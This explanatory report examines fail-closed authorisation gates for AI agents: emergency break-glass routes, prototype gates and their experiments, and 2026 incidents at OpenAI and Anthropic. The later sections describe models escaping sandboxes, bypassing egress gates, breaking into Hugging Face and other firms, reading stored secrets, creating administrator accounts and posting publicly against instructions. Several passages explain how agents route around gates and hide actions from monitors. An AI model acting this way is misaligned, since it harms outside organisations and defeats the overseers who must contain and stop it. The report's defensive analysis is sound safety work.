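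Compute jobs can wait in their existing queue. The egress gate has the least room for leniency because data that has left cannot be retrieved. The deployment gate is the easiest place to be strict, since failing closed normally leaves customers with the service they had. This becomes a problem when the current version is causing harm, and the return permit covers that case.

The harm of delay grows as an outage continues, so a long hold should go to a person, who can decide whether to make an exception. The gate should not open by itself after a set time, because an agent could then get past it by waiting.

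### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is a separately authorised and recorded emergency route past a gate. The name comes from fire alarms that anyone can set off by breaking a pane of glass, which makes their use noticeable. Break-glass access lets an operator keep the automatic rule strict, because a person can still get past the gate when blocking an action would do harm.

An emergency route has to work without the components that have failed. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage of its network could cut engineers off from the tools they needed to repair it. Only a handful of people could use its earlier emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. The company has since built backup authorization for 18 key services. In zwindler's case, the first emergency route ran through the failed API server, and a second route a layer below saved the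 cluster. Jarmak warns against a recovery procedure that works in tests but relies on credentials whose theft would also destroy the recovery path.

A fault can also block attempts to override it. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure at a data centre in its London region on 20 October. One of the two main power feeds was disconnected for repairs when the other failed. The controller that should have started the generators measured normal voltage on the far side of the disconnected switch, so it did not start them. A standby controller ran identical logic and made the same error. When staff tried to transfer the load remotely, the controller blocked the transfer because of the same false reading. The batteries had run out by the time staff restored power by switching to a standby supply, and the main disruption lasted just over six hours.

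The refund company could require two people, each with a physical key, to open the route. The route would allow only named actions, such as restarting the gate or deploying one urgent fix, and would close after an hour. The record should go to a separate log, because the outage may also affect the ordinary one. Someone who did not take part should review each use.

No agent should be able to use the emergency route. This is hard to ensure because an agent working on an engineer's laptop may be able to read the credentials stored there. A hardware key that a person has to touch is safer than a password in a file. Cloudflare's expansion of emergency access makes repairs faster but also creates more credentials to protect.

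### Breaking a gate on purpose

A gate can fail open by accident. Suppose a coding agent's harness runs a script before each command, and the script calls another program to verify the permit. If someone rebuilds the machine without that program, the script exits with an error. If the harness blocks only on an explicit refusal, every command then runs. The log contains no refusals, so the agent appears to have behaved well.

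Jarmak separates two questions that are confused in this case: whether a check ran reliably on the intended item, and whether its judgement is any good. A harness can settle the first by blocking the command unless the gate returns an approval containing that exact command's digest. Every few minutes, the company can also send the gate a harmless request that it must refuse, and raise an alarm if the request succeeds.

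A team can test the remaining failures by causing them in a test environment. For each row of the failure table, it can disable one dependency and submit two requests, one with a valid permit and one with an invalid one. It should then check the target itself, for example by confirming that no job started, because an action may have taken effect even if the gate returned an error. The team should also measure how long a stop takes, since an automatic shutdown can fail, as one did at OpenAI in September 2026.

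Crashes in the middle of a decision need their own tests. If the gate marks a nonce as used and then crashes before it starts the job, the permit is used up but the job has not started. If it starts the job and crashes before recording this, a retry might start it again. Jarmak recommends interrupting a system at several points, from before the work begins until after its completion is safely recorded, to check whether it recognises and suppresses repeated effects.

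A successful test shows only that a system works under the conditions tested. Google's faulty quota code was rolled out to every region without running. Venafi's engineers had completed the same upgrade on another environment earlier on the day their cluster failed. At the London data centre, a routine generator test had uncovered problems that needed repair, and the controller's error mattered only while one feed was disconnected for those repairs. A test plan should therefore include maintenance, upgrades and the first use of a new policy.

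Staff also need practice with emergency procedures. In April 2026, Cloudflare held a drill in which more than 200 staff used its emergency routes. After the London outage, Google tested the generators by cutting the utility power, and its staff at the site now rehearse the emergency procedure twice per shift.

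## Prototype gates tested in experiments

In 2026 several researchers built prototype gates for AI agents and tested them with forged identities, altered requests, copied permits and crashes. In the main tests, the gates that could block actions beforehand stopped all those the test's author had marked as unauthorised. The results were more mixed on how much legitimate work the gates also stopped, how long the checks took, and what happened when something failed halfway through an action.

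### Blocking unauthorised actions

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway designed to run on a different machine from the agent. Users sign every message with a secret key, and the signature also covers the session, the time and a nonce. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway applies the permissions of whoever sent the latest verified message in that session. Text in a web page cannot change whose permissions apply, even if it is presented as coming from the system's owner.

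Kodathala ran 15 language models through eight attack scenarios, five times each, and counted a scenario against a model if the model attempted the dangerous action in any run. One model refused in all eight scenarios, while two others attempted the action in five scenarios. The gateway blocked every attempt, but this was almost certain because the policy let only the owner use the tools the attacks needed, and the requester was never the owner. The result confirms that the gate behaves the same way regardless of which model is used.

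A second experiment tested the design with and without its identity check on attacks from nine case studies in an earlier study of misbehaving agents. The full design blocked all nine, while the version without the check, which looked only at the details of each call, blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner was allowed to use, and a policy that ignores who is asking must allow such a tool to everyone or to nobody. Kodathala wrote the reduced version for this comparison, so the experiment compares components of the design and does not test it against rival products.

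Santos-Grueiro tackles a different weakness, which is that agents take details of their actions from text that outsiders can write. A coding agent may need an error log to learn which file failed, but the word "approved" in that log should not count as an approval. His gate, called Context-to-Execution Integrity, requires separate authority for three things:

- each sensitive field, such as the file path or the approval status
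- the exact effect, such as the changes a patch would make to one version of a repository
- the decision to act at all, including any retry

All three must refer to the same manifest, a canonical record of the whole action. If any part of the action changes after approval, the manifest no longer matches and the gate blocks the action.

This gate let through no unauthorised field, effect or invocation in 400 episodes in which models worked on code repositories. In another test, four models wrote 240 actions freely, and Santos-Grueiro counted 45 unauthorised fields and 16 unauthorised invocations, none of which took effect. He also compared the full design with three simpler ones on 20 attack cases. The simpler designs rejected 12, 10 and 8, while the full design rejected all 20 and still allowed six legitimate actions.

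*ZeroGate* includes a similar comparison. Its author wrote 73 scenarios, adapted each to payments, email, deployment and storage, and repeated the set five times. That gave 1,360 requests that a gate should refuse and 100 that it should allow. None of the versions compared refused any of the 100.

| Checks applied | Wrongly allowed, out of 1,360 |
|---|---|
| All checks | 0 |
| All except evidence that the gate can record its decision | 80 |
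| All except the match with the approved action | 140 |
| All except whether the policy and other facts are current | 240 |
| Only the match with the approved action | 1,200 |
| Only the type of operation and the resource | 1,300 |

The fifth row shows that an action digest alone is not enough, because a request can match its permit exactly and still be expired, replayed or over budget. The table does not rank the checks by importance, since each count depends on how many scenarios the author wrote for that check.

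### Legitimate work that the gates stopped

Completed tasks matter as much as blocked attacks in these tests, because a gate that refused everything would block every attack. Kodathala measured both on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which outsiders insert text to redirect an agent. The policy allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that two models made on an attacker's behalf, but also a legitimate first payment to a new payee. With the policy in place and no attack under way, both models completed 80% of tasks, down from 100%.

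Neither model completed an attacker's full task even without a defence, so the gateway could not reduce the number of successful attacks. Kodathala accepts that, on this benchmark, the gateway did more harm than good for a model that already resisted the attacks. The gateway's useful effect came from the payee list, which any gate could enforce, not from the signed messages.

In Santos-Grueiro's 400 repository episodes, the models safely completed 231 tasks (58%). Seventy-three episodes failed because the software could not parse the model's output. In another 61, the model proposed a change whose effect was not authorised, though some of these may have been good changes that the rules were too narrow to accept. In the remaining 35, the change passed the gate and took effect but did not accomplish the task.

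Santos-Grueiro also used AgentDojo and recorded 199 safe completions in 720 episodes (28%). This rate is not comparable to Kodathala's 80% because it pools six experimental conditions and is based on a different selection of tasks.

Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 kinds of target, with 149 fields in total. The first audit found 18 faults, nine of them serious, including approvals written as free text and permissions that did not specify where they applied. He corrected the faults before the final audit. A company writing its first policies for a system it didn't design will probably make at least as many mistakes.

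### Approving an action in advance

Checking a permit delays the action, so the prototype in *ZeroGate* does part of the work earlier. Suppose a report must go out at noon, and the file and its destination are settled by eleven. The issuer can review the upload and sign a permit before noon. At noon the gate only has to rebuild the request from the data about to leave, compare it with the permit, and record the decision. A single database transaction marks the nonce as used, deducts from any budget and saves a receipt, so a crash cannot leave only some of these steps done.

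The author tested this with 4,800 small uploads to Microsoft's Azure storage. Half obtained their permits in advance and half on demand, and all went through the same issuer and gate. Every upload succeeded, and the stored files matched what the issuer had approved. The final step starts when a worker program picks up the upload and ends when the gate admits it. The table gives the time within which 95% of final steps finished and the average time for the whole process.

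| Uploads handled at once | Final step, on demand | Final step, in advance | Whole process, on demand | Whole process, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Advance approval shortened the last step but lengthened the rest of the process, mainly because each upload waited for the rest of its batch to get permits. In one upload that the author traces in detail, 1,162 of the 1,295 milliseconds were mostly spent waiting. The method therefore helps only when the wait would have happened anyway. It would suit the refund company's new model, which is already finished and waits while a manager reads the test scores, but not an agent that chooses its next web page after reading the last one.

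The paper also asks when the quicker check is as good as a full review at the moment of action. In simplified form, the guarantee is

Admit(*a*, *t*) ⇒ Review(*a*, *t*) = allow

where *a* is the action and *t* the time of the gate's check. If the gate admits an action, a fresh review at that moment would have allowed it too. The reverse need not hold, since the gate may refuse an action whose permit has expired even though a reviewer would approve it again. The guarantee depends on several conditions. The issuer must have decided correctly, the permit must cover every fact the decision relied on, and those facts must still be true. The gate must also receive a faithful account of the request, and use up the permit in one indivisible step.

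The prototype does not guarantee the condition about current facts. Its gate compares the permit with a stored copy of the policy, and both can be out of date. If an engineer suspends an agent centrally and the gate has not received the update, the old approval still works. Shajari tests one part of this problem in scenarios with a trading agent. A gateway rejected orders whose authority had changed since their approval, before they reached a simulated broker. The tests cover only that setting and did not use a real market.

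Testing also uncovered a timing fault in the ZeroGate prototype. The gate read the clock before it waited for its turn to use the database, so a permit could expire during the wait and still pass. The author fixed the fault and repeated the upload and fault experiments.

Kodathala reports a far smaller delay, at most 0.03 milliseconds, but that covers only a local evaluation of the policy, while the ZeroGate figure includes rebuilding the request, verifying a signature and writing to disk. A company that puts the gateway on another machine has to add the network trip to Kodathala's figure. Both delays are small compared with the time the model took to respond, which ranged from 1.1 to 12.5 seconds per call in Kodathala's tests.

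### When an agent acquires something new

Checking a request does not always reveal what it will produce. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine an agent permitted to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only server. The price, payment and delivery are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator's credential and an open network connection. A gate that checked only the purchase would approve it.

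The design quarantines whatever the provider returns. A separate component reads the provider's records to determine what the new resource can do, and the agent can use it only if the task allows those powers in combination with the ones the agent already has. For example, a task might allow an agent to read sensitive data or to publish, but not both. Spending limits don't catch forbidden combinations or free resources. An agent could enrol four free helpers when its task allows one. An agent that returns a purchase for a refund may also keep the credential.

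Each later use of the resource needs its own single-use permit. The gate rechecks the permit and uses it up at the same instant the effect becomes final, so the permission cannot lapse between the check and the effect, provided every effect goes through the gate.

Zhu and Wang replayed 60 scripted sequences of events covering five kinds of resource. The system accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They then connected it to Docker, a tool for running containers, in 18 further cases. Both legitimate cases ran to completion, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorised container. They also proved eight safety properties mathematically, assuming, among other things, complete mediation and truthful records from the provider. A related test used parts of OpenAI's and Google's agent software, but only to send fixed calls, so it could not show what a model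 does after a refusal. The design excludes any service that can neither keep its credentials away from the agent nor sit behind a gateway.

### When the reply never arrives

Suppose a support model uses its refund tool to request a $40 refund. The gate admits the request and sends it to a payment company, but the connection drops before a reply arrives. The payment company may not have received the request, may have paid, or may still be processing it. If the gate treats the request as failed and lets the model try again, the customer may receive $80, but if it treats the request as successful, the customer may receive nothing.

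A careful design would handle the refund like this:

1. Before sending anything, the gate saves the full request with an operation number and marks the permit as used.
2. When the connection drops, the gate records the outcome as unknown. If the agent presents the same permit again, the gate refuses it.
3. The issuer signs no new permit for this refund while the outcome is unknown. Without this rule, the agent could simply ask for another permit.
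4. The gate asks the payment company what became of that operation number.
5. If the company has no record of it, the gate sends the saved request again under the same number. A repeat-safe service recognises a number it has already handled and returns the first result instead of paying twice.
6. If the permit expires before the gate has an answer, or the payment company no longer keeps the number, a person investigates.

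Step 5 has to keep the same number because the first request may still be on its way when there is "no record" of it. The number also has to be part of the action digest. Munoz's canonical form leaves request numbers out, so an agent could change this one and the payment company would treat the repeat as a new refund.

The two protections limit different kinds of damage:

| | The service acts on every request it receives | The service recognises repeats |
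|---|---|---|
| **Reusable permit** | Any number of refunds | One refund for each operation number, but a new number brings another |
| **Single-use permit** | One refund at most if the gate never resends, and possibly none | One refund, once a retry gets through |

*ZeroGate* reports one test of each half of this problem. In the first, the author killed the program after the gate had admitted an upload but before anything was sent. The permit was used up, but no file existed. The gate refused to admit the upload again, and the author then completed it by sending the saved request. In the second, the upload succeeded and the author discarded the reply. Sending the same request again returned the same version label, which indicates that the service had not rewritten the file.

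Those retries were safe because the storage service created a file only if none with that name existed, and the software compared the contents with the approved hash. An ordinary email system has no comparable safeguard, so after a lost reply someone must either resend the message and risk a duplicate or leave it and risk that it never arrived. The recovery also finished before the five-minute permit expired, and the prototype has no procedure for a connection that stays down longer.

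Santos-Grueiro's gate faced 29 attempts to use a permission across ten fault cases. It rejected 19, recognised two as retries and produced no duplicate effects. This gate, too, relies on the receiving system to suppress repeats. Zhu and Wang make this reliance an explicit assumption. The provider must include the operation's key in its receipt and be able to report authoritatively how the operation ended. Unresolved operations stay in quarantine.

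If one system controlled both the permit and the effect, using up the permit at the same instant as the effect would remove the uncertainty. The refund company could do this for its own deployments by keeping the used permits and the current model version in one database and changing them in one transaction, but it could not do this with a payment company's records because it doesn't control them.

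### Watching jobs on research clusters

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system built for scientific computing clusters. It addresses the case where a job has already passed admission and its agent, running with a researcher's valid credentials, reads something that turns it against the researcher. The agent opens only files that the researcher is allowed to open, and the data can leave inside the encrypted messages that the agent normally exchanges with its language model.

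In AEGIS, each job has a profile of the files, destinations, tools and volumes of data that its task needs. A program on every machine observes the job's system calls and regularly sends signed evidence to a central verifier. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because one may leave data in a shared folder for another to send out. When a job breaks its profile, AEGIS uses Slurm, the cluster's scheduler, to slow the job, withdraw its access to files, suspend it or end it, depending on the severity.

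With evidence arriving every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues implemented, typically in less than a second. It raised no false alarms on the legitimate workflows they tried. The profiles alone detected 75%, and detection reached 100% only when the team added patterns from known attacks, which Li and colleagues note attackers can disguise.

AEGIS does not hold actions until it has verified them, so it is not a fail-closed gate. Data could leave before verification, and a connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry 125 megabytes in one second, which is more than enough for a file of customer records. AEGIS could still strengthen a gate that grants jobs leases. The issuer could refuse to renew a job's lease whenever evidence from AEGIS stopped arriving, so a job that disabled its monitor would lose its permission to run when the lease expired.

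### Shadow runs and routes around the gate

Suppose a gate in shadow mode, which records its decisions without enforcing them, marks 50 of 10,000 requests for refusal. All 50 still take effect, so the log cannot show what an agent would have tried next if refused. It also omits actions that never reached the gate.

Kodathala observed such actions in tests with two agent programs, whose own tools for commands, files and web access stayed switched on alongside the gateway. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway, so the gateway's log would have shown nothing wrong. Kodathala gives three remedies, each of which works only if the operator sets it up: a program that checks for overlapping tools, a network whose only exit is the gateway, and credentials that stay on the gateway's side.

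*ZeroGate* recommends that operators test for such routes by calling the protected service directly with the agent's real credentials, then stopping the gate and confirming that no other worker can perform the action. The prototype would not withstand a hostile caller, because its upload service checks that a receipt matches the request but not that the gate issued it. Anyone with the service's access token could forge a receipt. Santos-Grueiro lists the bypasses to check for each kind of target, such as direct file access, alternative network clients and package install scripts. He claims no protection for a route that an operator leaves open.

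### Test authors, attackers and scale

The people who designed these gates also wrote most of the tests. One author supplied the scenarios, the correct answers and the policy for the 1,460 requests in *ZeroGate*. The gate made no errors in 1,360 refusals. If the cases were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.28% of unauthorised requests being wrongly admitted. The cases are variations on 73 templates, so even that figure is only descriptive. AgentDojo and the earlier study of misbehaving agents provide some outside material, but Kodathala and Santos-Grueiro wrote the policies that their gates applied to it.

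Most of the attacks were fixed in advance, and none of the headline results comes from an attacker who studied a gate, failed, and tried a different plan. The lack of adaptive attacks matters most for AEGIS, which needed known patterns to reach full detection, and for policies whose limits an attacker could learn and stay within. It matters less for checks such as digest comparison, because knowing how the gate works does not help an attacker make a changed request match.

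No outside team appears to have repeated any of the experiments. Kodathala published the code, Santos-Grueiro released his records for reviewers, and the ZeroGate archive lets readers recompute its results from the original data. Recomputing the results would expose an arithmetic mistake, but not a flaw in the experiment's setup. The "independent checker" whose output matched Zhu and Wang's results was a second program, not a second group of researchers.

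None of these experiments ran at the scale of a frontier developer. The upload experiment used two small cloud machines and at most 32 uploads at a time. Zhu and Wang came closest to testing compute admission, by starting a few containers. No experiment put newly trained model weights through a deployment gate, and Tan and colleagues have so far published only a plan for this.

The designs would also be harder to run in larger systems. With advance approval, the final step took about 8 milliseconds on average, so a gate that handled one action at a time would admit roughly 125 a second. A developer with thousands of busy agents would need many gates, all sharing the same record of used nonces. Kodathala's gateway can keep that record in a shared store, but it also has a simpler setting meant for a single machine. An operator who ran several copies on that setting would lose the protection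 against replays without seeing an error.

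## Incident reports from AI developers in 2026

Researchers wrote most of the prototype attacks in advance. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported real side effects that their models caused without permission. The table compares four of these cases.

| Case | Effect | Gate that should have prevented it | What was wrong with the gate | What ended the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents, July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Egress | Agents bypassed it | Staff stopped the tests, days after the break-in |
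| Anthropic's test runs, disclosed in July | Models entered the systems of three organisations | Egress | A misconfiguration left the network open | One model stopped itself, and a public registry removed another's harmful package; no safeguard stopped the third |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, disclosed in July | The model posted on public GitHub against instructions | Egress | The model bypassed it | Staff closed the post and paused access to the model |
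| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | The model sent messages to a public chatbot | Egress, including the name service | A misconfiguration left a gap | A person stopped the run by hand |

In all four cases, the protection failed at the edge of the network. A compute admission gate could have helped by refusing to start a run whose network was not properly closed. A deployment gate would not have helped, because none of the effects depended on releasing a model.

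### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests in sandboxes without direct internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents reached the internet on 8 July and searched for answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

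METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

On 9 July, OpenAI's egress gate refused one agent's direct connection. The agent then got out through a supporting service that had its own internet connection, which OpenAI had not gated. The agents later obtained the key that the service used to sign credentials, and made themselves administrators.

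OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, six days after the last recorded intrusion at Hugging Face, so its response did not end the attack. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July and made its role public the next day.

OpenAI then blocked the test from starting anywhere in its research environment, which is the simplest form of compute admission gate. It removed the supporting service and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. High-risk workloads now have two separate layers of network isolation, and OpenAI introduced stricter rules for training jobs in August.

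OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had monitors for models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its August monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

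OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude entered the real systems of a total of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

The models did not have to break out. An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation, so they initially took real systems for part of the exercise. The incidents ended differently:

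- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the registry's own security system removed it.
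- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. Even this model stopped only after it had broken in. A closed network would have prevented all three intrusions, regardless of the models' assumptions.

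Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It notified Irregular and started contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic said that checking every internet path before the tests and watching the logs as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company announced changes to containment and monitoring, and new rules for outside testers, at the end of August. Anthropic also assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

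### The post on public GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It was told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the challenge's rules instead, which were to submit a pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past a sandbox that should have blocked outside access, a point at which earlier models had given up.

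OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same challenge.

OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other failures. It had found that steps that look acceptable individually can lead to a result nobody would approve, so it added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI also trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks.

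Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to these incidents. The model also may not attempt the same action twice.

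### Detecting, deciding and stopping

In an incident on 20 September, detection worked much better than stopping the model. The model, which was in training, was trying to find information about a person and was limited to saved web pages. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*, a Hebrew news account, reports that the model made at least 20 queries, some only to test the connection.

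Srugim, Diario TI and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) all report an alert within about 15 minutes and, after the automatic shutdown failed, a manual stop about two and a half hours later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

These accounts probably all derive from OpenAI's incident report, so their agreement is little extra evidence. Other journalists quote passages directly from the report that confirm the gap in the network and the later pause, but not the timings or the failed shutdown. So those details are less certain than the dates and counts for July, which come from OpenAI itself.

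*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Neither assumption covered whether anything would stop the run after an alert.

A developer has to detect a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The 2026 cases failed at different steps.

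| Event | Detecting | Deciding | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Nobody stopped the test |
| OpenAI, 19 July | An alert came 11 days after the agents reached the internet | Staff investigated for some hours | Staff began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert |
| Anthropic, April to July | The earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months | Anthropic decided on the day its review began | Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day |
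| OpenAI, 20 September | Monitoring raised an alert within about 15 minutes | A review began within three minutes, but there was confusion about whether to stop | Automatic shutdown failed, and a person stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert |

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced the suspicious activity to the cyber test but let it continue. Another team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Cyber tests restarted on 7 July, and the agents were online the next day. A gate could have required a new permit for the restart, but the decision point might well have granted one if it did not have the findings from May and June.

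In the hours between the alert on 19 July and the first stops, agents read 956 secrets from a store of OpenAI's credentials and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Stopping the runs did not undo this, and responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They had shut down all known workloads using that family of models by 23 July, but found and shut down another version on 29 July.

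The September delay was also longer than the 30 minutes staff have to dismiss a severe alert under OpenAI's rule. If the rule covered this alert, the run continued for about two hours too long.

A 30-minute lease would have ended the run within half an hour of the alert if the issuer had broken down or had refused to renew the lease while the alert was unresolved. In August, OpenAI was already working on a similar change that would end a test if the staff it paged did not respond within a short time. Control Room, announced in November, makes the stop itself faster.

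After the September incident, OpenAI restricted the name service to approved names and types of query. Srugim reports that OpenAI also added blocks in two separate security mechanisms, either of which should have prevented the incident. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company improved its shutdown systems and monitoring before it resumed frontier training.

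### Successes, missed effects and untested permits

Incident reports are written after something goes wrong, so they seldom show how often a gate worked. OpenAI mentions the connection its network refused on 9 July because the same agent later got out another way. If the agent had stopped there, the refusal might have been recorded only in a log. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but this is not a gate's failure rate, because in many of the other runs the agent may never have tried to get out.

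The reports also leave out incidents that nobody detected. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The company found most of these cases only because it searched its old records.

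In another case, the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment.

Developers also choose what to publish. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents had targeted a wiki, only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Without a standard, a developer may publish more incidents because it looks harder or discloses more of what it finds, even if no more incidents occurred.

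We can only infer whether a permit check would have stopped these incidents. It would most likely have stopped the GitHub post, because a permit to post to Slack would not have matched a request to GitHub, but only if the gate covered the route the model found. In September, the messages left through the name service, so a permit check at the web proxy could have worked perfectly and still not stopped them.

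Anthropic's tests had an open network, so a permit gate would have stopped the models only if someone had first closed the other paths to the internet. At OpenAI in July, the agents gained administrator control of the supporting service, so they would also have controlled any permit check inside it. A separate gate outside that service might have stopped them, but only if its keys were not among the credentials they collected.

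### Isolation and other layers

OpenAI now states that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It wants several independent controls to prevent a breach, several to detect one and several to limit the damage. Its own record supports this. Agents escaped the isolated July environment through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI strengthened the isolation in August, but a model found another gap in September. During the pause that followed, OpenAI's testing agents also escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune.

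Developers also can't isolate a model when a test needs an internet connection. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic explains that the institute had deliberately given the model access. OpenAI describes a similar test of its own models, in which the institute enabled the internet so that agents could find tools as a real attacker would. Both tests needed the connection, but a gate that checked each request could have limited what the models did with it.

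The argument for stronger isolation is that monitoring usually detects an action after it has begun. In September, even a 15-minute response came too late to stop the first messages. If the connection does not exist, nobody has to notice or interpret an alert. Ordinary isolation would have been enough in Anthropic's case, since the models used a connection that should have been closed. The repeated failures at OpenAI can also be read as evidence that its isolation was still too weak, with too many services left connected.

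OpenAI has strengthened isolation and monitoring together, which is consistent with both views. Making the two layers fail independently is harder. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a breach of isolation had put detection at risk too. The Straits Times reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw earlier in 2026 that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

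Removing connections should come first, since that works even when nobody is watching. The monitor and the mechanism for stopping a run then need their own credentials and machines, which an agent that has taken over its sandbox can't reach. Otherwise a single break-in could disable all three safeguards.
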